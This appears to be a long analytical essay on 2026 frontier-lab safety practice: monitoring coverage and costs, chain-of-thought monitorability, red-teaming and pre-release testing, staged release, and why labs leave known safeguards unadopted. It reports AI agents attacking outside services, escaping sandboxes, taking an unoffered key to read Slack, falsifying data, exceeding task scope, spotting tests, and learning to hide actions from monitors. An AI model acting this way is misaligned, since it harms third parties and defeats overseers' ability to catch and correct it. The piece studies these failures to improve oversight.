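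Outsiders have checked very little of this. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks inside OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research and found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they estimated the monitoring covered roughly 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic they considered, and that METR has not verified OpenAI's statement that it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards. By OpenAI's own account, its internal monitoring has reached the fourth of the five stages of adoption, but outsiders have not yet confirmed this for the present system.

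### Wider coverage or better detection

A lab can stop more bad actions by monitoring more of its agents' work, building a monitor that detects more, or responding better to flags. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that monitors cover 60 percent of what a lab's agents do and flag 80 percent of the bad actions within that share, and that reviewers act in time on half of those flags. The lab then stops 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24 percent, of all bad actions.

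| Situation | Coverage | Bad actions flagged | Flags acted on | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| Full coverage | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Better monitor | 60% | 95% | 50% | 28.5% |
| Better response | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43.2% |
| Models learn to hide, old coverage | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Models learn to hide, full coverage | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

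From this starting point, implementing known practices clearly helps more than developing a better monitor. Full coverage adds 16 percentage points and requires no new research. A monitor that misses only one bad action in 20 adds 4.5 points and might take a research team years to develop. Faster and more reliable reviewers would add even more than full coverage.

Once models learn to hide bad actions, research can help more than wider monitoring. If the monitor catches only 10 percent of bad actions, extending it to everything the lab does adds just 2 percentage points. Restoring detection to 80 percent would then add 35 points at full coverage, but somebody would first have to find out how.

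The example assumes that bad actions are spread evenly over the lab's work. If they are twice as common in the unmonitored 40 percent, the lab initially stops only 17 percent of them and gains even more from full coverage. If they are spread evenly and the other numbers stay the same, a lab with coverage between 75 and 94 percent would stop 30 to 38 percent of bad actions, close to the 40 percent that full coverage allows. Even then, the unmonitored work may contain most of the danger if it consists of hacking tests run by the most persistent models.

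Which case a lab is in depends largely on whether its monitors can still read what a model is planning. The July agents discussed their plans openly, so labs seem to be nearer the first case for now. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading a model's written reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and answers alone. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from measures it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

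Labs may be able to avoid some of that loss with practices they already know. They try not to reward a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because that could teach it to conceal what it is doing. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused it to do so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and added technical protection against a repeat. This implementation failure could have made a research problem worse, so the two kinds of work are less separate than they appear in the table.

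### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a lab with a fixed supply of chips would have to run about a sixth fewer agents. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but a lab can calculate the loss and absorb it.

Blocking also takes time. If an agent carries out 1,000 actions in an hour and each has to wait one second for approval, the hour's work takes almost 17 minutes longer. A lab can reduce the delay by holding only risky actions for approval, such as those that reach the internet or delete data, and reviewing the rest while the agent keeps working. But it must list the risky actions in advance, and the disguised credential in OpenAI's test shows how a series of acceptable steps can defeat such a list.

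False alarms are probably a greater burden, because bad actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them bad, and the monitor flags 80 percent of the bad ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 80 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. They would soon start dismissing alarms too quickly. A second check that keeps 80 percent of the real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones would leave 64 real and about 100 false, which a small team could investigate properly, but it would also discard 16 bad actions that the first check had caught. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

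A monitor can have a worse side effect in training, where a model that earns less reward whenever it is caught misbehaving may learn to avoid getting caught instead of behaving well. Anthropic therefore had to modify the classifier from its tests before using it in training environments, and it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it did this work.

A lab that monitors its agents also monitors the employees who use them. The records contain employees' questions, unfinished ideas and mistakes, and perhaps the draft of a complaint about the company. Employees who think their managers read all this may move such work to tools the lab doesn't monitor, which reduces coverage. A lab can have software read the records first, show people only the flagged passages, and log who opens them. These safeguards need no new research, though strict limits on access could slow a responder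 who has 30 minutes to decide whether to stop an agent.

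## Red-teaming, testing before use and staged release

Before anyone uses a model, a lab can test the model's capabilities, try to break its safeguards, and decide who will get access. Labs follow these more visibly than most other safety practices, at least for public products. The backlog is mostly in how early they test, how much time they allow for it, and what they let outsiders see.

### The order of the steps

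A careful lab starts by testing a new model for dangerous abilities. If it finds any, it adds safeguards, tries to break them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then releases the model to a few users, watches what happens, and widens access only if nothing serious goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum describes the steps up to the decision as typical of its members' safety frameworks.

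Labs switch off some safeguards for capability tests, but a model trained to refuse can still look less able than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 63 percent of 60 questions about the practical side of making biological weapons, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. For some other tests, OpenAI therefore used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers dangerous requests.

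Red-teamers attack the finished product with its safeguards on to find out what an ordinary customer could do, which a capability test does not show. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. They should also test each safeguard alone, because a strong classifier can hide that the model behind it refuses almost nothing. OpenAI used other models to search for jailbreaks in Astra, and one part of the search took about 200,000 chip-hours. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and OpenAI says it added countermeasures.

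Someone with the authority to block a release then has to decide whether it goes ahead, weighing matters that the tests don't measure, such as whether recent countermeasures will hold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. They can refuse, and OpenAI later pulled a successor, Astra 6.1, as insufficiently aligned, according to thezvi. But a lab can also change its own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

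A small release can expose rare failures that testers are likely to miss. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 sessions. Testers who run 10,000 sessions have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If 1,000 early customers run 100 sessions each, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63 percent. If the lab instead launches the model to 10 million people right away, it should expect about 100 cases by the time each person has used it once. Early customers also bring tasks that no tester thought of. The lab learns from a small release only if it watches closely and waits long enough before giving more people access.

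### Who tested Astra

OpenAI let several outside organisations test Astra before its release on 3 September. The system card gives a testing time in days for only one of them.

| Tester | Version and access | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Near-final version, with its written reasoning visible | Three days, two of them with high-volume access | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
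| UK AI Security Institute | Astra in simulated hacking tests, with its written reasoning visible | "Limited", with no figure | Astra attacked forbidden outside targets in 60 of 499 runs |
| SecureBio | Pre-release version, one without refusals on biology, and two with safeguards | Not stated | With safeguards, Astra refused 83 percent of harmful requests and allowed 95 percent of harmless ones |
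| Irregular | Astra in sandboxes without internet access | Not stated | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | Version with safeguards | Not stated | Instructions hidden in outside material misled Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Connection that shows which safeguard blocked a request | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

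The UK institute's result shows why a lab should not rely only on tests it designs itself. OpenAI's test, based on the Hugging Face attack, gave models very hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking a nearby service. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted such attacks in 55 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The institute built a simulated hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 12 percent of runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. Astra may have worked out that the targets were simulated, and the institute is still investigating how much that affected its behavior. Even so, Astra looked more reliable at staying within its task in OpenAI's test than in the institute's.

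The institute also found that an easy change, ruling out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, reduced the attacks to 2 in 500 runs. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents, so clear instructions should count as a known practice.

Testers also need time for long attempts. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place. OpenAI's own experts let Astra run for much longer, with up to 64 helper agents. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI doesn't report how long Irregular's attempts lasted, so the difference in results may have another cause. Still, the browser attacks took 41 hours in total, which would be more than half of a three-day test.

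The number of runs matters as much as the number of days. Apollo saw Astra falsify data in 0.17 percent of runs, so a tester who could do only 100 runs would have had about a 16 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Many testers are similarly limited, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, because they often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Some told Axios that labs now give them days to test a model before release, when they used to give them weeks. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing window was short and partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

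It also matters whether testers get the version that people will use. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, along with a version that had its refusals removed. Apollo got a near-final version of Astra, which was probably close enough for most purposes. But a lab can also change what a model does by building it into a new product. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Testers who had studied Astra on separate tasks in August could not have known how it would behave when running continuously as an agent.

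### Testing before employees use a model

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks the usual testing comes too late because a capable misaligned model will do harm during training or internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. OpenAI's agents were already attacking the package server in May, during training, which supports his view.

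OpenAI has since moved some tests earlier. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so employees cannot use the model until it passes. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra at first, then made it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. These steps were new in the summer of 2026, although testing a tool before giving it to staff is an old idea.

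One of OpenAI's methods suits this purpose well. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had earlier given to other models and simulated how Astra would have continued them. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI calls such behaviour very rare, and the monitor flagged about one task in 1,600. At that rate, if employees gave Astra 10,000 tasks a day, there would still be about six cases daily, so a model that passes the test still needs monitoring.

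Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security work may begin at once. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, which could give testers at least 20 times as long as Apollo had with Astra. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps to the 14 days. A log of every internal job that used the new model would largely answer this objection if an outsider could read it.

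To cover training itself, a lab would have to test saved copies of the model at intervals during the run. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some support to testing during development. On 7 August, OpenAI warned about the model's cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from tests over the previous few days. The release was still almost four weeks away, so the company could act on the result.

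### Claude Mythos Preview: one model for a few users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited who could use it. About a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, received the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in free use. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. According to the card, Anthropic restricted the model because it could find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, without human help.

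Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks (Fortune, 2026). The head start helped to the extent that software makers fixed those flaws and their customers installed the fixes, which the figure doesn't measure.

By June the programme had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the critical blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Anthropic then released a version with safeguards to the public. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody outside the company can check his estimate, but four months is a long time when rivals release new models every few weeks.

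Tech Trenches argues that such warnings also work as advertising. It notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or fundraising step, but admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. A warning can be both sincere and useful for sales. The Discord group that reached the model without permission on its first day got in by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. An unguessable address and tighter control of contractors' accounts are basic security measures, so poor execution weakened an otherwise careful release plan.

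### GPT-6 Astra: most of the model for many users

OpenAI gave most people a restricted version of Astra that helps to find and repair flaws but refuses most work that could serve an attack. "Alpha testers" got the full cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), they include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name the companies. Verified defenders can apply for a version called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says it will widen access after watching how the alpha testers use the model.

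OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and it has partly measured this effect. Security staff often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows whether an attacker could use a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, the general version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for such exploits and Daybreak Blue completed 92 percent. A defender outside the programme can therefore get help with a repair but will struggle to learn which of 50 flaws to repair first.

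In the weeks before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and strengthened isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In its research clusters, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it again.

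Staged release didn't account for all of that time. Fortune's report attributes a delay of some weeks to the general pause after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had isolated its tests properly in the spring, it could probably have released Astra sooner with the same safeguards. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* describes the release as a repeat of Anthropic's performance in April, with OpenAI alone deciding who counts as a defender. That is a fair complaint about who holds power, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have let everyone use the full model.

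### What labs could grant tomorrow, and what is scarce

A lab could remove many of the limits on outside testing if it chose to. It could give each tester a separate connection with a high usage limit and promise a minimum number of days with a near-final version. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that access depends more on the lab's choice than on technical difficulty. METR received that model's raw reasoning, but Apollo did not, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Giving Apollo two more weeks would have delayed Astra by at most two weeks, and perhaps less, because the release was on hold for part of August anyway.

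Testers are in a weak position to demand any of this. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks that dependence is why testers get short windows and limited connections. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. The embedded evaluators have won better terms on publication, but most testers have not.

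Good tests are harder to find. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws, even at its lowest setting, so that test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. The score may also be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds such tests, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular test, based on unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy these flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. A test the size of ExploitBench would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million and would lose much of its value once the software makers fixed the flaws.

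OpenAI took a cheaper approach and rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, so Astra couldn't have memorised them. It still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two zero-days during the test. Other testers could do the same, but they would need newly public flaws for every new model.

In biology, the difficulty is partly scientific. OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether a model could help an expert design a novel pathogen, and wrote of each that it was hard to say what score should count as a warning. More days of testing would not have solved this problem. OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

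There are also few organisations that can do this work. Irregular tested Astra only weeks after the failures in test environments it had supplied to Anthropic, and a lab that wanted to replace it would have few alternatives. Training more specialists takes years, but labs and governments could start paying for it now. The shortage is partly the result of an earlier decision not to.

### When rivals catch up

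The obvious objection to staged release is that restricting a model protects nobody once a rival sells an equally capable one. By 1 May, less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable and could also carry out a complete simulated attack on a network. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Full Network Attack Simulation* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's reason for restricting its model no longer held.

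That conclusion goes a little too far. OpenAI ran classifiers on GPT-5.5, so the public could not necessarily use all of the model's capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also now all reserve their most capable cyber versions for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. A rival that catches up and applies similar limits does not cancel the benefit of the earlier restriction.

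The objection is stronger against developers who publish their weights, because nobody can restrict a model once its weights are public. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, and their developers keep publishing weights, defenders have about that long to prepare for attackers with the abilities of today's best model. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years. Staged release can therefore help defenders protect the most important systems first, but they won't have time to repair everything.

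The other reason to release a model slowly is to find faults in the model itself, and this reason holds regardless of what rivals are selling. If Astra sometimes takes a key it was never offered, OpenAI is better off discovering this with a hundred customers than with 10 million.

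## Why known practices go unadopted

A lab could at any time give outside testers two more weeks with a model, or check that a sandbox cannot reach the internet. Labs have often done neither, and there are at least six possible reasons. The practice may take too much time or computing power, or rivals may gain from the delay. The lab may lack engineers who can do the work, or nobody may be responsible for it. The people in charge may think the risk is small, or they may doubt that the practice works.

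Outsiders can't observe a company's motives directly, and a spokesman will naturally name the most respectable one. But different causes should leave different evidence. If cost were the only cause, for example, labs would have neglected only the expensive practices.

### Cost in speed and computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of keeping AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on old hardware. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

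The team did research, so its treatment shows how a lab divides its chips but doesn't explain why a lab skips a practice that already exists. However, known practices such as monitoring need chips from the same limited supply.

Cost does not explain the failures of 2026 well. Giving each workload its own credential takes almost no computing power, and Anthropic could have discovered its open internet connection by trying to load a website. Yet in August OpenAI took the expensive precaution of keeping its largest training run on hold for weeks. Safety had not become cheaper between May and August, so something other than cost must have changed the company's mind.

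Fear of losing business is a better explanation when a safeguard repeatedly annoys customers. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi, Amodei says Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic has kept the classifiers, but a lab that cared less about safety could loosen its own to win those customers.

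### Competition and the promise to pause

Competition can stop a lab from adopting a practice even when its benefit to the world far exceeds its cost. Suppose a month's delay costs a lab $1 billion because customers go to its rivals, but lowers the expected damage from AI disasters by $5 billion. If the lab would bear only 5 percent of that damage, it would be paying $1 billion to save itself $250 million. Now suppose four such labs all wait. Their customers have nowhere else to go, so the delay might cost each lab only $300 million. Together the labs would avert $20 billion of expected damage, saving each of them $1 billion. Each lab should therefore welcome a rule that makes all of them wait, even though it would not wait alone.

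Anthropic used this kind of argument when it withdrew its best-known promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

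Anthropic's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. It also judged that the old policy had only partly worked. By the company's account, as summarised by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy had led to stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and lawmakers then put the idea into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But it had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had been slow to act.

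Critics focused on who now decides. thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will release a model whenever its own arguments for doing so seem reasonable to it. He adds that the company had already changed some of the old requirements when they became inconvenient. In *The Voluntary Brake*, theaimonitor writes that "a voluntary brake works only while the driver consents." Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting that the company does what it says.

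Amodei told Calvin the change was necessary for flexibility, which is a different reason from competition. Even a lab without rivals might want to rewrite a rule that turned out to be badly designed. Anthropic has used that flexibility. The changelog in the policy's July edition lists four further versions in the 19 weeks after version 3.0. The dates don't show how much each version changed, but anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy has to keep checking which version applies.

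Despite competition, Anthropic made sacrifices on its own. In the same month that it dropped the promise, it began withholding Mythos from the public. It lost sales as a result, though it could still use the model and train better ones. Later that year it also gave up some progress by pausing its riskier training environments in August and then delaying its next model. OpenAI was pausing some of its own work for part of that time, which made slowing down less of a disadvantage. Competition therefore seems to have discouraged Anthropic from binding itself in advance more than from slowing down. Losing the promise is still serious, because a rival deciding whether to slow down can rely on a binding promise but not on a decision Anthropic has yet to make.

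If competition is the real obstacle, a lab should support rules that bind everyone. Amodei does, and has proposed a federal law. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. A company's support for regulation is good evidence of its motives only if the regulation could stop it from doing something it wants to do.

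### Too few engineers, or engineers doing other work

If a lab were really short of staff, it would have vacancies it could not fill at any reasonable salary. This is probably the case in a few specialities, such as designing secure chips or building hard tests of hacking ability. For most of the backlog, the evidence suggests that labs have the staff but assign them to other work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic found more than 100 existing employees to move to safety projects.

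David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, says that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or on keeping the financial system from collapsing. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). thezvi writes that OpenAI does not hire such people and that he knows of no other leading lab that does.

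Other industries employ safety engineers, so the labs lack them mostly because they have chosen not to hire them. Robinson can speak only for the colleagues he met, and OpenAI may have a few he didn't meet. An engineer from a nuclear plant would need months to learn how AI agents behave before she could design safeguards for them, so the labs had reason to hire such engineers a year earlier.

### Work that belongs to nobody

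Some practices go unadopted because each person involved assumes that someone else is handling them. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test environments had internet access, and neither company checked. At OpenAI, the staff on call in June had no clear rule about when to stop a test, so they let it run.

OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganised or lost the people responsible for managing its most serious risks. It disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. That October, Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned and the company broke up his team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The catastrophic risk official in that headline left his post in 2025. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Johannes Heidecke, a later head of safety, has also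 left. People change jobs often throughout the industry, and spreading safety staff among product teams can be sensible. But new department heads inherit promises they didn't make, and they may not know about all of them.

To find out whether missing responsibility caused a failure, an investigator can ask who had the authority to prevent it and what would have happened to that person if they had not. If nobody can name such a person, the fix is easy because the lab only has to appoint one and give them a clear rule. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms is an example of this kind of fix.

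A clear rule still depends on working equipment. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that during the September escape, OpenAI's monitor alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as it should have. OpenAI already had the rule by then, and staff responded within minutes, so unclear responsibility can't have been the only problem.

### David Robinson and the low estimate of risk

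Robinson thinks the deeper cause is culture, as he wrote in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026). He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, including Astra's, so he repeatedly saw how OpenAI behaved under deadlines.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, blames iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards when they appear. In his view, this approach starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports. In an interview for WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he explained that a tired aircraft mechanic may tick the wrong box, but fail-safes prevent that mistake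 alone from causing a disaster.

This optimism amounts to a low estimate of risk, since a person who plans to fix a problem afterwards assumes that it will be small enough to fix. People can be optimistic in this way and still give grave warnings about AI in general. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a history of DeepMind, points out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with worries about safety, and that OpenAI and then Anthropic each set out to be safer than an existing lab. Despite those worries, the founders or their engineers could have thought that next week's hacking test was harmless.

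OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It had done both in the previous two months. But its pauses in August and September followed escapes, and Robinson criticises this very method of correcting course after an accident.

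Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, replied that the core of the critique was "substantial and correct", because AI has not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. He added that practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. An employee has little to gain by publicly agreeing with someone who has just denounced his employer, so Achiam's reply supports Robinson more strongly than another resignation would.

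Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team's job was to explain the models to outsiders. He could see whether launches left time to work carefully, but was less able to judge whether a particular sandbox would contain a model. He also came from outside the circles that have long predicted an AI catastrophe, so he had no earlier position to defend.

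He is less convincing when he says the trial-and-error culture served OpenAI well until recently. Leike made much the same complaint in 2024, when the models could do far less, and thezvi objects that labs should have prepared for today's models before they had them. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. thezvi finds a much stronger safety culture among Anthropic's technical staff, but has also met employees there who expect to muddle through because they run things better than their rivals. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

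The best single explanation for how quickly OpenAI acted after 20 July is that it had underestimated the risk, because a risk estimate can change overnight, while costs, rivals and staff numbers cannot. But the attack also brought bad publicity and legal trouble, which made doing nothing more damaging, so a company that had known the risk all along might have reacted in the same way. In future, before each risky test, labs could record how likely they think an escape is. These records would show whether they had misjudged the danger or had known about it and gone ahead anyway.

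### Doubt that a practice works

Sometimes a lab has an honest reason to think that a recommended practice would achieve little. RAND's specialists disagreed about several of the strictest security controls, so a lab that hesitates over those shares its doubts with some experts.

A similar dispute concerns how much anyone can learn before release. Brundage now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He accepts that some lessons come only from experience, but says the term gave companies "license to sloppiness". They released products with flaws they already knew about, which sped up the launch without teaching them anything. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" answered that the approach had been a massive success, and that if scaling models much further is now too dangerous, iterative deployment is how the company will have learned it. His argument applies to problems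 nobody foresaw, but not to a shared credential, whose dangers security engineers already knew.

People who doubt a practice can usually test it. OpenAI could have tried its coding product's safeguards on the hacking tests in the spring, but it waited until after the July attack to learn how well they worked. Nobody seems to have argued in the spring that this would fail, so probably nobody thought it was worth trying.

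### What has moved practices into use

The dates of the main changes in 2026 give some idea of what makes labs act.

| Change | Date in 2026 | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | April | Its own finding that the model could exploit unknown flaws without help |
| OpenAI cuts its research environment off from the package server | 20 July | Its discovery, the same day, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
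| Anthropic searches the records of its hacking tests | 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure of the attack |
| OpenAI announces stricter rules for work on Astra | 7 August | Tests of Astra's hacking ability in the previous few days, and the July attack |
| OpenAI promises embedded evaluators | September | Anthropic's promise of the same |
| METR's staff start work inside Anthropic | October | Anthropic's promise in September |
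| OpenAI announces its first embedded assessments | November | METR's start at Anthropic, and the White House accord |

**Incidents** prompted labs to adopt practices fastest, in some cases within a day. An incident at one lab can also prompt action at another. Anthropic found its own three break-ins only because OpenAI had admitted to one. But labs mostly respond to whatever has just gone wrong. The July attack led to better sandboxes and monitoring, but gave labs much less reason to look for spies among their staff. Relying on incidents also means that labs act only after someone has been harmed.

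In what Amodei calls the "race to the top", a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors copy it so as not to look worse. Amodei says this happens largely through recruiting, as new employees tell the companies they turned down what drew them to Anthropic. He asks each new employee to do this, and writes that the other companies respond "almost without fail" once a few have. He says customers and the media sometimes have similar effects. The mechanism works best for a leading lab, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

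The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits Amodei's account, and so does OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators. But OpenAI made that promise in the same month as Anthropic, too soon for word to have reached it through many job candidates, so publicity is a likelier explanation. OpenAI's evaluators also got much less access than Anthropic's, which suggests that promises spread more easily than the practices they describe. Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread through recruiting or say when one did, so nobody can check that part of his claim.

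The same forces can also lower standards. A lab whose policy still has conditions for halting development can now drop them and point out that Anthropic did so first. But employees can pressure a lab by leaving as well as by joining. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither was acting responsibly. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown soon afterwards, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Coxon prompted it.

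**Customers** had no visible influence on the changes in the table. Most cannot see how a lab isolates its tests, and some would prefer weaker safeguards in biology. A large corporate customer could require proof of good isolation in its contract, but it would be paying mainly to protect other people.

**Law** has so far influenced labs' documents more than their conduct. SB 53 was already law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not make anyone check a sandbox. It lets developers choose most of the contents of the safety frameworks they must follow. Calvin says that Anthropic responded by writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defends this framework, too, as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is correct, Anthropic did what the law required, and a law requiring specific precautions inside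 the lab might have led it to adopt them.

### When more time would help

The cause of a backlog determines whether extra time reduces it. If the lab is short of staff, extra time can help a great deal. Suppose a lab has 200 engineer-months of unfinished safety work, new models add 15 more each month, and 20 engineers work on it full time. The backlog shrinks by 5 engineer-months a month and disappears after 40 months. If a slowdown halves the new work to 7.5 engineer-months a month, the same 20 engineers finish in 16 months.

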